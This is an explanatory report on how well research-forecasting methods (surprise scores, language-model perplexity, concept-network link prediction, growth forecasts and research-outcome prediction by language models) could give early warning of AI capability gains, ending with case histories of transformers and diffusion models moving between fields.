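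A made-up example shows how new combinations of ideas can be less useful on average but more likely to be breakthroughs. Suppose the usefulness of inventions follows a bell curve. Familiar combinations have an average score of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, while new ones have an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 6. If a breakthrough needs a score of at least 20, about 1 in 2,300 familiar combinations will be breakthroughs, compared with 1 in 44 new ones. New combinations are about 50 times as likely to succeed by this measure, but 98% of them still fall short. About 16% of new combinations also score below 2, compared with 0.4% of familiar ones.

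Successful papers often limit this risk by being unusual in only a few respects. *Atypical combinations and scientific impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) compared how often pairs of journals appear together in the reference lists of 17.9 million papers with how often they would by chance. Papers whose references were mostly very conventional, but included a few rare pairings, were about twice as likely as the average paper to be highly cited.

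The evidence on distance alone is less consistent. *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* studied 9.2 million interdisciplinary articles from 2000 to 2012. According to the summary in *International Research Collaboration*, about 70% of the pairings between disciplines were associated with higher citation impact, and statistically rare pairings of journals had the highest impact. The same study notes that earlier research conflicts. In Dutch physics, for instance, interdisciplinary programmes had less impact than programmes at the core of the subject.

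### Surprising papers and their citations

In *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, Shi and Evans (2023) compare each paper with a forecast of what researchers would publish that year. They used 19.9 million biomedical papers, 541,448 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents. For papers, they separate content (the keywords that describe the work) from context (the journals it cites). A paper can combine familiar concepts while drawing on journals that researchers rarely cite together, or the reverse.

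The model gives every keyword a profile of probabilities across a set of hidden groups, which turn out to resemble scientific fields. The closeness of several keywords is the probability that they all belong to the same group. With only two groups, a keyword with the profile (0.9, 0.1) and another with (0.8, 0.2) have a closeness of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.74. If the second keyword's profile is (0.1, 0.9) instead, closeness falls to 0.18. The model predicts how many papers will contain a combination by multiplying its closeness by a measure of how prominent each keyword is. A paper is more surprising when its combination of keywords is less probable under the model.

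The model predicts ordinary research well. Shi and Evans measure its accuracy by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For combinations of content, the AUC was 0.98 in biomedicine, 0.97 in physics and 0.95 in patents. However, the false cases were random combinations, most of which would look absurd to a specialist. More importantly for early warning, a high AUC shows that the model can predict most research, but the surprising papers are by definition the ones it rated unlikely.

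Shi and Evans call a paper a hit if it is among the 10% most cited of its year. In biomedicine, the papers with the most surprising content were about twice as likely as a random paper to be hits, and those with the most surprising context were about four times as likely. Nearly half of the papers that were most surprising in both respects were hits. The most surprising patents were only about twice as likely as random ones to be hits.

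Surprise in content and surprise in context were almost uncorrelated. For example, one of the 15 most cited papers of all time introduced a widely used tool for searching protein and DNA databases. The combination of journals it drew on was more surprising than that of 97% of papers, but its content was more surprising than that of only 15%. A monitor that tracked only keywords would have missed it. The same could happen with important AI methods, many of which are also general-purpose tools.

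Surprising successes in biomedicine and physics came most often from researchers who published for an audience outside their own field, on a problem that audience already knew. In biomedicine, papers whose authors published furthest from their own field were 3.5 times as likely as random papers to be hits. The pattern did not hold for patents, perhaps because inventors move between fields so often that doing so is not very informative.

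Fleming's lower average and these high hit rates may both be right, because Shi and Evans studied only papers that had passed peer review. Suppose researchers attempt 1,000 unusual projects and 1,000 familiar ones. Only 50 of the unusual projects survive peer review and the researchers' own doubts, and 25 of those become hits. Of the familiar projects, 500 are published and 50 become hits. The hit rate among published papers is then 50% for unusual projects and 10% for familiar ones, but the rate per attempt is 2.5% for unusual projects and 5% for familiar ones. Shi and Evans expect the success of surprising papers to depend on the scepticism those papers have to survive. Their results are therefore a better guide to published work than to ideas that have only been proposed.

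### Components that wait for others

*A Dynamic Network Approach to Breakthrough Innovation* (2012) criticises studies of recombination for describing an invention only as it first appeared. An invention's value can change later as other discoveries arrive. Fink, Reeves and colleagues turned this idea into a forecasting model in *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation* (2016). In their model, a component's usefulness is the number of additional products it lets someone make, given the other components they already have.

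The model's test data were words made from letters, recipes made from ingredients, and 1,158 software products made from 993 development tools. A cook with 127 of the 381 ingredients could make 597 of the recipes, including 89 with cocoa and 43 with cayenne. With all 381, the cook could make 56,498 recipes, including 4,801 with cocoa and 7,950 with cayenne. Cayenne tends to appear in more complicated recipes, so its usefulness depends more on having other ingredients. Reversals like the one between cocoa and cayenne were rare for letters but common for software tools, which suggests that the tools most useful to a young software firm can differ greatly from those most useful to an advanced one.

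Fink and colleagues derive a rule for forecasting these reversals. If the number of ingredients grows by a factor of x, the number of possible s-ingredient recipes that use a given ingredient grows by a factor of about x^(s − 1). When the kitchen triples in size, three-ingredient recipes grow 9-fold in number and five-ingredient recipes 81-fold. Applied to the small kitchen, the rule predicts 3,569 cayenne recipes and 1,485 cocoa recipes in the big one, correctly putting cayenne ahead.

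However, the forecast was too low by more than half for cayenne and by about two-thirds for cocoa, and it got their order right only because of one recipe. That recipe, a cayenne dish with eight ingredients, adds 3^7, or 2,187, to the prediction. Without it, cayenne's predicted total would be 1,382 recipes, still behind cocoa's. The components most likely to surprise people are those used in complicated products, and early on there are few complicated products to learn from.

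A simpler case shows why a forecaster would need to know how many components an inventor already has. Suppose a technology has 20 possible components and any three make a product, for a total of 1,140 possible products. An inventor with 10 components can make 120 of them, and an inventor with 15 can make 455. The first two components add no products, the tenth adds 36 and the twentieth adds 171, even though no component is better than any other. An observer who judged components by their immediate results would dismiss the early ones and credit the last with a breakthrough.

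Now suppose the inventor with 15 components is about to receive a sixteenth, drawn at random from the remaining five. The inventor can already make 455 products, and the new component will add 105 of the 685 still missing. A forecaster who knows only these totals has to give each missing product the same chance, about 15%. A forecaster who also has a list of the possible products and their required components can do somewhat better, giving a 20% chance to each of the 525 products that need one more component and no chance to the 160 that need two or three. To name the 105 products in advance, the forecaster must also know which component is coming.

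Nobody has such a list for AI. Researchers often learn what a capability requires only by building a system that has it, and most sets of three methods probably make nothing useful. Fink and colleagues' rule doesn't need a complete list because it uses only the products that people can already make. But it predicts how many products will use a component without identifying them. A company could use that to decide which skills to acquire, but a regulator could not use it to predict what an AI system will be able to do next year.

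### Prescience and perplexity

Two recent measures are designed to separate surprising work that changes a field from surprising work that leads nowhere. In *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones*, Lockhart, Sourati and colleagues (2026) call a paper prescient if it was surprising when it appeared but would be ordinary two years later. They calculate surprise as the negative logarithm of closeness, the quantity in the earlier example, and prescience as the fall in surprise over the two years. A pair of keywords with a closeness of 0.18 has a surprise of 1.7. If research shifts so that closeness rises to 0.66, surprise falls to 0.4, giving a prescience of 1.3.

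The measure improves on citation counts because it shows whether other researchers took up the combination, even if they forgot who tried it first. *The Innovation Recognition Paradox* (Biliotti, Riccaboni and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 261,452 single-author papers and stresses the contrast with papers that remain surprising. A fall in surprise does not prove influence, because a paper may only have been early to a trend that would have come anyway. Some of the fall may also be noise. If the model overestimates a paper's surprise at publication, a later estimate will tend to be lower even if the field has not changed.

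Prescience can't serve as an early warning because nobody can calculate it until two years have passed. Lockhart and colleagues contrast it with emergence, the predictable growth of areas whose concepts are already moving closer together. In their data, China leads in emerging areas, while the United States and Europe produce more prescient work per paper, especially in unusual combinations of sources. This contrast is a problem for forecasters because the changes a concept network can extrapolate differ from those that redirect research.

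A language model can score a paper on the day it appears by its perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts the text. The model assigns a probability to each word or part of a word in turn, and perplexity is the exponential of the negative average logarithm of those probabilities. A perplexity of 9 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among nine equally likely continuations.

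Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, scored the abstracts of more than two million papers with five open models. They used only papers published after each model's training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. Replacing words with synonyms changed the scores by less than half a standard deviation, which suggests that perplexity reflects more than odd phrasing. One of the models, Llama-3-8B, gave these averages:

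| Group of papers, from Zhang and Evans | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| Nominated by experts as surprising | 13.20 |
| Cited in *Nature*'s list of ten people who shaped science in 2024 | 12.25 |
| *Chemical & Engineering News*' fascinating findings of 2024 | 12.19 |
| Retracted research articles | 12.09 |
| *Physics World*'s top ten breakthroughs of 2024 | 11.02 |
| Other research articles | 9.15 |

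Celebrated papers score clearly above average, but so do retracted papers, which had a higher average than the physics breakthroughs. Perplexing papers were also more likely to appear in both the most and least prestigious journals, with similar increases in the odds. This matches the wide spread that Fleming found in patents, and Zhang and Evans conclude that "surprise alone is insufficient for predicting success".

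In an analysis of 8,005 conference papers, reviewers disagreed more about perplexing papers and rated them slightly higher on average, though the correlation was as low as 0.03 for some models. The most perplexing journal papers received fewer citations in the short term. Zhang and Evans expect these papers' influence to grow, but most of the papers date from 2023 or later, so this has not yet been confirmed. They also warn that a new experimental technique or dataset may not show up as unusual language. This could be a serious gap in AI, where a better training method can matter more than a new concept.

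### Using surprise to decide where to look

The strongest claims for recombination come from looking back at successes. *Scientific Creativity* describes an analysis of 100 breakthrough discoveries and 100 historic inventions, which found that every one combined existing elements. This doesn't help a forecaster, because failed inventions are presumably combinations too. Fleming, Shi and Evans, and Zhang and Evans avoid this problem by comparing successful work with other work, but they still start from papers and patents that exist. A forecaster working before publication faces billions of improbable combinations, nearly all of them worthless.

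Citations are also a poor measure of AI capability. They reflect attention from other researchers, which *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* describes as dependent on the field and sensitive to social and institutional dynamics. Biliotti and colleagues found that women's papers received less citation credit than equally innovative papers by men. An AI paper can collect thousands of citations for introducing a convenient dataset, while a company may never publish the method behind a large capability gain. None of these studies compared what an AI system could do before and after a surprising paper.

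The best reply to these objections is that an observer only needs to know where results vary most and look there first, not predict which unusual idea will succeed. In the bell-curve example, an observer would find about 23 breakthroughs among 1,000 new combinations and probably none among 1,000 familiar ones. A computer can do this screening within hours by scoring the perplexity of every new paper.

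Suppose a monitor flags the most surprising 2% of a year's roughly 12,000 papers at the leading AI conferences, and half of those 240 papers become hits, as in the most surprising biomedical group. An expert could read them in a few months and would find about 120 hits, compared with 24 in a random sample of the same size. But a tenth of all the papers, about 1,200, are hits by definition, so the monitor would miss nine out of ten hits. Surprising capability gains are also much rarer than hits, and the biomedical figures may not apply to AI.

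AI laboratories and government institutes that already employ people to read new research could sensibly use a surprise score to choose some of the reading. The readers would still have to work out which capability a paper might make possible and which components are missing.

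## Can a map of AI papers show which ideas will be combined next?

A map of AI papers can predict fairly well which concepts researchers will soon mention together, largely because popular concepts keep gaining new connections. It is much less useful for identifying the few combinations that will matter. Such maps are still better than patent networks for this purpose, because they have thousands of times more pairs of nodes to make predictions about.

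### Ranking ten million pairs

The best-known test is Science4Cast, a forecasting competition that ran from August to November 2021. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2022) describes the competition's design and compares ten methods, several of them competition entries.

The team started with 143,000 papers on AI and machine learning posted online between 1992 and 2020. Software picked out recurring phrases from the titles and abstracts, and the team removed those that weren't concepts. This left 64,719 concepts, such as "neural network" and "decision tree", which became the nodes of a network. Two concepts are linked if any paper mentions both in its title or abstract. The network has about 18 million links, an average of 553 per concept, but these are fewer than 1% of the 2.1 billion possible links.

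Each method took as input the network as it stood one, three or five years before 2021 and a list of ten million pairs of ideas that had no link yet. It then ranked the pairs from most to least likely to be linked by 2021. In a second version of the task, a pair counted as linked only if at least three papers had combined the two ideas by then.

Krenn and colleagues scored the rankings by AUC, the share of comparisons in which a pair that connected ranks above one that didn't. With two pairs that connected and three that didn't, there are six comparisons, and a ranking that gets five of them right has an AUC of 0.83. The best methods reached 0.93 for a single new link and more than 0.99 for links made at least three times.

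Two very simple methods came surprisingly close. The first, preferential attachment, assumes that well-connected concepts will gain the most new links. It gives concepts i and j the score

s(i, j) = kᵢ + kⱼ

where kᵢ is the number of links that concept i already has. (The usual version multiplies the two numbers, but some concepts had no links yet, and multiplying would have given all their pairs a score of zero.) The second method, common neighbours, counts the concepts that already have links to both:

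s(i, j) = |Γ(i) ∩ Γ(j)|

where Γ(i) is the set of concepts linked to i. Suppose concept A has 5,000 links, B has 400 and C has 300. Preferential attachment scores A and B at 5,400, and B and C at only 700. But if B and C share 250 neighbours while A and B share 200, common neighbours ranks B and C first.

Preferential attachment and common neighbours require no training and use nothing from the text of the papers except the links between concepts. Preferential attachment still beat some of the methods that learned from past data, and common neighbours was consistently close to the best of them. The winning entry combined decision trees with a neural network and used many hand-picked measures of how popular, how close and how fast-changing the concepts were. Methods that learned their features from the data did worse.

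### Why popularity predicts so much

A few concepts have an enormous number of connections. "Neural network" and "deep learning" have the most, but "real world", "experimental result" and "large scale" are also in the top ten. A phrase that appears in thousands of abstracts will eventually appear in the same abstract as almost any other phrase. Predicting a link between "experimental result" and a new training method is therefore easy, but it doesn't help show which ideas researchers will combine.

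Krenn and colleagues also found that the network became more centralised over time, with a smaller share of concepts accounting for a larger share of the links. They suggest that AI researchers were concentrating on a few dominant methods or using more consistent terms. In either case, a forecaster who predicts new links involving the most connected concepts will do well.

This probably explains the near-perfect scores for links made three times, which Krenn and colleagues call "quasi-deterministic" and leave for others to investigate. Two concepts that go from no shared papers to three within a few years are probably very active, so they are easy to tell apart from a random pair of obscure phrases.

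Every method in the test also benefited somewhat from hindsight, as the patent forecasts of Pichler and colleagues did. Krenn and colleagues took their list of concepts from papers published up to 2020, so the 2015 network already had nodes for phrases that became common only later. The list contains only phrases of at least two words, so "transformer" could not be a node by itself, although "transformer model" could.

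### What an AUC of 0.93 is worth

Only about 1–3% of the pairs in the test went on to connect. Anyone acting on the forecasts has to consider how rare these connections are, but AUC doesn't reflect it, because it always compares one true case with one false case.

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the ten million pairs will connect. Suppose also that a method's scores are normally distributed both for these 200,000 pairs and for the rest, with the same variance but a higher average for the pairs that will connect. An AUC of 0.93 then means that the two averages are about 2.1 standard deviations apart. If the forecaster accepts a false-positive rate of 5%, the method catches 67% of the pairs that will connect, or about 134,000. But it also flags 5% of the other 9.8 million pairs, producing 490,000 false alarms, so only about 21% of the flagged pairs will connect.

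A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more links:

| False-positive rate | New links caught | Pairs flagged | Flagged pairs that connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67% | 624,000 | 21% |
| 1% | 41% | 179,000 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 16% | 41,000 | 76% |

These results are good if the goal is only to predict what researchers will write about, since picking pairs at random would be right 2% of the time.

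They work much less well if only a few new links matter. Suppose one new link in 1,000 leads to a surprising capability gain, so there are 200 to find. If these score like any other new link, the 5% threshold flags 134 of them among 624,000 pairs, or about one in every 4,700 flagged pairs. The strictest threshold in the table flags only 32 of them, or about one in 1,300. Surprising combinations may well score lower than ordinary new links, since fewer people are working towards them. If the 200 score no higher than pairs that never connect, the 5% threshold flags ten of them, or one in 62,000.

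A higher AUC doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Suppose a method predicts which pairs will be linked at least three times with an AUC of 0.995, and only 0.1% of pairs will be. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method would identify 91% of those pairs, but only one in 12 of the pairs it flagged would be correct.

### Adding citations

Krenn and colleagues acknowledge that predicting a link does not show how important it will be, and suggest adding a measure of success, such as citations. Gu and Krenn (2024) did this for quantum physics and optics in *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*. Their network links 37,960 concepts using 21 million papers. For each unconnected pair, they calculated 141 features describing the concepts' popularity, similarity and citation history. A neural network then predicted whether papers combining the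 pair would reach a set number of citations within three years.

With the threshold set at 100 citations, the AUC was 0.948. This was a fair test of forecasting, because the neural network was trained on data from 2016–2019 and made predictions for 2019–2022. However, a pair that never connects can't collect citations, so a method could score well just by predicting links. Gu and Krenn therefore ran a second test using only pairs that did connect. The neural network had to distinguish pairs with at least 100 citations from pairs with five or fewer, and its AUC fell to about 0.67. It ranked a pair with five or fewer citations above a highly cited one about a third of the time, even though the test excluded pairs with 6 to 99 citations.

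Gu and Krenn also ranked all 694 million pairs that were still unconnected in January 2023. The top prediction was "renewable energy" and "cancer cell", which they describe as "a very high-risk bet". Both are large and heavily cited subjects, which may be the main reason the pair ranked first.

Maillart, Chataing and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics*, report AUCs of 0.954 to 0.967 for forecasts one to five years ahead in quantum computing, robotics, advanced materials and neural implants. They use only features that an expert can inspect. The most informative one at short horizons is the Adamic–Adar index, which counts the neighbours two concepts share and weights each by 1/log(k), where k is the neighbour's number of links. A shared neighbour with 10 links therefore counts four times as much as one with 10,000, which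 reduces the influence of phrases like "experimental result" that link to many concepts.

These AUCs are higher than those in Science4Cast, but the task is easier. A forecast counts as correct if the pair has a link in the target year, and the model's inputs include whether the pair is already linked. For forecasts five years ahead, that was the most informative input. The test therefore seems to reward the model for predicting that existing links will persist, whereas every pair in Science4Cast started without a link. Maillart and colleagues say they forecast "structural precursors" of breakthroughs, meaning links that form or strengthen. They leave it to later work to test whether those links lead to influential research.

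*Bridging Concepts* (Yoon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) returns to computing, using papers from three conferences on data mining and information retrieval. Its system, MiroGraph, uses several language models to design features for each pair of concepts and build a classifier from them. A new pair counts as successful if its papers collect at least five citations, and about 15% of new pairs meet that threshold. In the harder test, MiroGraph learned from pairs that emerged in 2022–2023 and made predictions for 2024–2025. Between 28% and 51% of the concepts in the test pairs were missing from the training pairs.

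MiroGraph scored 0.62 to 0.64 on this test, compared with 0.58 to 0.61 for Gu and Krenn's method. The scores are macro F1, which balances false alarms against misses, and guessing would score about 0.5. This is a modest success, on test sets that Yoon and colleagues built so that half the cases were true. If only one pair in 1,000 were true in practice, a method that was right 64% of the time about both true and false cases would be correct about roughly one in every 560 pairs it flagged.

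*PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring only the top of the ranking. It uses 98,000 AI papers from October 2023 to September 2025. In one of its tests, a method receives a new paper and predicts which earlier papers later researchers will build on together with it. If 50 earlier papers are correct, the score is the share of the method's top 50 choices that are among them. The best method scored 0.19. Popularity worked very well in Science4Cast, but here, ranking papers by how often others had already built on them scored only 0.01, probably because the most popular papers overall are seldom the ones that go with a particular new paper.

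Ajith and colleagues also tried to predict changes in the share of AI papers that cover both topics in a given pair. This share might rise, for example, when one area adopts another's methods. Across 4,334 pairs, the most accurate of several simple methods was to assume that the existing trend would continue. This explained only 19% of the variation, but nothing else they tried did better.

### Forecasting fast-growing topics

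Another approach is to forecast the growth of whole topics. This predicts research activity, but a sudden influx of researchers into a topic may indicate that a new combination of ideas has started to work.

In *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020) sorted about 40 million papers into roughly 100,000 research communities, or clusters of papers that mostly cite one another. They count a community's growth as exceptional if its share of all publications grows by more than 8% a year between its highest point so far and a date three years ahead. They start from the highest point so that a recovery from a bad year doesn't count as growth.

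The forecast combines four indicators: how recently a community reached its peak, how new its papers are, whether those papers have started to cite newer work, and how many appear in leading journals. The first two have the most weight, so the forecast depends mainly on how recent a community's activity is.

They judge the forecasts by a measure from meteorology, the Critical Success Index:

CSI = hits / (hits + false alarms + misses)

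Suppose 100 storms occur, and a forecaster issues 150 warnings, 50 of them correct. That gives 50 hits, 100 false alarms and 50 misses, so the CSI is 25%. Klavans and colleagues use a CSI of 25% as their benchmark, describing it as roughly the state of the art for predicting a major storm three days ahead.

The forecasts did better than that in computing. Of 3,261 communities in 2014, 172 went on to exceptional growth. The method caught 65% of these, and 43% of its flags were correct, which gives a CSI of about 35%. In computer vision and language, it caught 77%, and 51% of its flags were correct. Eight of its ten most confident forecasts in computing came true, including those for software-defined networks and the internet of things.

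A real forecaster would probably do worse. Klavans and colleagues flagged 1.5 times as many communities as actually grew, a number nobody could have known in advance. They also fitted the weights to forecasts from 2013 and 2014, so the 2014 results are not an independent test. The figures also leave out communities with fewer than 20 papers that year, and a surprising development could easily start in one of those. With them included, the CSI was below 25% in every year.

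The results of a similar model support this doubt. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used a model with four indicators in its public Map of Science. *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*, a post from the centre's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), reports that only about 10% of the clusters the model flagged grew as predicted. In the data ETO used to build a replacement, fewer than 9% of clusters grew that fast, so the old model may have been little better than chance. The replacement is a neural network with 141 indicators, and ETO reports large gains in accuracy. But ETO tested it on different clusters from the same years as the training data, which is easier than predicting growth in a later period.

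Even a correct forecast of this kind may be a poor guide to capabilities. Using data up to 2018, Klavans and colleagues also listed ten AI topics that they expected to grow exceptionally fast over the next three years. One was few-shot learning, in which a system learns a task from a handful of examples. It had only 53 papers in 2018. In 2020, OpenAI presented its language model GPT-3 as a few-shot learner, so the method had picked a relevant topic. But the list included neither transformers nor large language models, and Klavans and colleagues forecast only that more papers would appear.

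### Asking language models which idea will work

Concept networks leave out whether a combination works. Several recent studies have asked language models to predict this directly.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could predict which of two competing ideas would do better on most of the benchmarks in a paper. They collected the pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting past a model's safety training. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs, gave it a tool for finding relevant papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs that each included an idea published after the model's training data ended. It was right 77% of the time. Leading models of the time did no better than guessing without this training.

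The system also beat human experts, though on a small sample. It predicted correctly for 29 of 45 pairs of ideas about language processing, while the majority vote of five researchers was correct for 22. Its accuracy fell from 77% to 64% on ideas that nobody had published. This might be because conference papers mostly report ideas that worked, which could make their results easier to guess, but the test on unpublished ideas was also small.

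This is closer to a capability forecast than anything a concept network provides. But the system predicts only which of two ideas will win, not by how much, and someone must already have written both ideas down. A follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), found that smaller models with similar training could match or beat the leading general-purpose models. It did not measure how well the smaller models would work for choosing which ideas to pursue.

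Past experimental results appear to help a great deal in predicting new ones. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tested predictions with more than 2,600 records of experiments on training and running AI models. When a language model had access to lessons from earlier experiments in the same setting, the rank correlation between its predictions and the actual results rose by 0.27. This often helped more than switching to a different model or letting the model reason for longer. AI companies have far more of these records than outsiders do, so they can probably foresee their own advances better.

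Predicting when an advance will happen is harder. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested six leading models on advances across science. The models could often identify a plausible way for an advance to come about, but were much less reliable at predicting whether and when it would. They were overconfident, and they tended to predict dates that were too late, which is the error an early-warning system most needs to avoid.

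Vague forecasts can also look more successful than they are. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave language models the recent papers on one of 52 machine-learning topics and asked for five ideas that researchers would soon pursue. Another model checked whether any papers from the next few months matched those ideas. When the models worked from a short summary of the field, at least one of GPT-4.1's five ideas matched a later paper 76% of the time, compared with 95% for Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model.

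The smaller model's advantage may come from making broader forecasts, since it is unlikely to understand the field better. Li and colleagues found that its forecasts were broader, but could not tell how much of its advantage came from that. With an average of 313 new papers to compare against, a forecast like "better methods for retrieving documents" is almost certain to find a match.

### Likely links and surprising ones

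Krenn and colleagues point out that the links their methods rank highest "are predictable, thus potentially not surprising by themselves", which is the most basic objection to using link prediction to find surprises. Language models may also tend to produce conventional ideas. When Ajith and colleagues used GPT-5 to help simulate a year of AI papers, the simulated papers were less varied than the real ones and became less novel as the year went on.

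As a remedy, Krenn and colleagues propose searching for anomalies, possible links with extreme properties. Gu and Krenn took a step in this direction by picking out pairs with high predicted impact whose concepts had little in common or had few citations so far. They offer these pairs as suggestions for researchers and did not test whether such pairs succeed more often than others. There are also too many candidates. If one in 10,000 of the unconnected pairs in the AI network counted as an anomaly, there would be about 200,000 to investigate, and unusual combinations seem to fail more often than familiar ones.

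The objection is weaker than it seems, because a link that a map ranks as likely can still surprise the researchers it affects, particularly if its two concepts belong to communities that rarely read each other's papers. To find such links, someone would have to ask specialists in advance how likely they consider the same pairs of concepts to be linked, then look for pairs that the map ranks high and the specialists consider unlikely.

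The studies by Krenn and colleagues and by Gu and Krenn compared forecasting methods only with one another. Maillart and colleagues did compare their forecasts with expert opinion, using a book on quantum technologies that two of them had helped to edit, but they counted agreement with the experts as a success. For early warning, correct forecasts that the experts had not made would be more valuable.

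## How have methods moved from one area of AI to another?

Researchers have often tried AI methods in a new area well before those methods produced a large gain there. In six cases between 2018 and 2023, involving four well-known methods, clear success came from about seven months to almost three years after an early published attempt. A spillover network could have shown most of these moves between areas in advance, but not when an attempt would succeed or how large the gain would be.

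### Transformers: from translation to images

Most translation systems before the transformer read a sentence one word at a time, which made them slow to train. The transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), processes all the words at once during training. In a step called attention, it calculates how relevant the other words are to each word and blends in information from them in proportion. After three and a half days of training on eight chips, the transformer beat the best earlier systems at English-to-German translation by more than 2 points on a 100-point scale. The paper ends with a plan to try the method on images, audio and video, so its possible move to those areas was public from June 2017.

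Eight months later, five of the transformer's eight inventors and two colleagues trained one to generate small pictures by predicting each pixel from the ones before it (Parmar, Vaswani and colleagues, 2018, *Image Transformer*). *A Survey on Visual Transformer* (2020) calls this the first step in bringing transformers to image generation. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the measure of prediction error fell by less than 2%, from 3.83 to 3.77. The new model beat all the earlier models compared in *Image Generation Models* (2026) except PixelSNAIL, which combined attention with an older design.

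One obstacle to using attention on images was the amount of computation. Attention compares every piece of the input with every other piece, so treating each pixel of a 224 by 224 picture as a piece would require about 2.5 billion comparisons each time. Parmar and colleagues reduced this by comparing each pixel only with its neighbours. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, instead cut the picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and treated each square as a word, which left 196 pieces and about 38,000 comparisons.

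Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the Vision Transformer in October 2020 as an alternative to convolutional networks, which scan a picture for small patterns. Convolutional networks have some assumptions about images built in, such as that neighbouring pixels belong together and that an object stays the same when it moves across the frame. A transformer has to learn this from examples. When trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, the transformers scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. With 303 million pictures from a private Google collection, the largest transformer classified 88.55% of ImageNet test pictures correctly, compared with 87.54% for a leading convolutional network trained on the same collection, and used about a quarter of the computing time.

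The benefit of a larger transformer depended on data too:

| Pictures used in initial training | ImageNet accuracy with 86 million parameters | ImageNet accuracy with 307 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 77.9% | 76.5% |
| 14 million | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| 303 million | 84.2% | 87.1% |

With the smallest image dataset, the larger transformer performed worse than the smaller one. A researcher who had only that dataset would have had good reason to give up on transformers for images, and even more reason not to build a bigger one.

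The training method mattered as well as the amount of data. Two months later, Touvron and colleagues (2020), in *Training Data-Efficient Image Transformers & Distillation through Attention*, reached 83.1% with a transformer of the smaller size and no pictures beyond ImageNet's 1.3 million, mainly by training the model differently. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also acknowledge a very similar model from earlier in 2020, which used squares of 2 by 2 pixels and worked only on small pictures. A concept network would already have linked transformers with images by then, but it was new for the combination to work so well at scale.

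### Transformers: from text to proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In CASP, a contest held every two years, researchers predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet made public. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes slow improvement from the mid-1990s to 2016, then sharp gains in 2018 and especially 2020. DeepMind's first version of AlphaFold competed in 2018. According to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*, its main component was a convolutional network, so protein prediction was already using a method from image recognition.

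Transformers had been applied to proteins by April 2019, when Rives and colleagues trained one on 250 million protein sequences and found that it had learned information about structure. The large gain came with AlphaFold 2 in the 2020 protein structure prediction contest. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 on one of the contest's summary measures and the runner-up scored 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*.

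It is hard to know how much of this gain came from the transformer. AlphaFold 2 uses attention throughout, and part of its training resembles that of BERT, a language model that learned by filling in hidden words. But it also has a component that helps keep the distances among any three amino acids geometrically consistent. Jumper and colleagues built one version of this component with attention and one without. Each gave high accuracy alone, and the two together did better. They also adapted a technique from image recognition in which a model learns partly from its own confident predictions. A citation map could have shown that protein prediction drew on both language and image research, but not that the result would be nearly three times as accurate as its closest rival.

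### Diffusion models: from images to proteins and robots

A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise that has been added to real examples. It then generates new examples by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) took the idea from the physics of how ordered states become disordered. Few researchers worked on the method for about five years. In June 2020, Ho, Jain and Abbeel's *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* showed that it could match the best image generators of the time on some tests. They wrote that they looked forward to trying it on other kinds of data, and Abbeel is best known for his work on robots.

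Early attempts to use diffusion in two new areas appeared in May 2022. Anand and Achim used it to generate protein structures, and Janner and colleagues used it to plan the movements of simulated robots.

Protein design is roughly the reverse of structure prediction, since the designer starts with a desired shape or function and needs a protein that has it. Watson, Juergens and colleagues first released the results of *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (2023) in December 2022. As *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* explains, they started from RoseTTAFold, a network that could already predict protein structures, and used it to turn randomised protein parts into realistic backbones. In one set of laboratory tests, 19% of the proteins designed to attach to a chosen target did so, roughly 100 times the rate of the team's previous method.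 Training the same network from scratch worked much less well. Applying diffusion to protein design therefore also required good structure prediction, which a forecaster watching only diffusion research would have missed.

*Diffusion Policy*, published by Chi, Feng and colleagues in March 2023, applied diffusion models to robot control. The system learns from human demonstrations and generates short sequences of movements from noise. This approach helps when there are several good ways to do a task. If half of the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a method that averages them steers straight into it, whereas a diffusion model can pick one side. Across several sets of robot tasks, the method improved on the best earlier ones by an average of 46.9%.

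### Human preferences: from games to assistants

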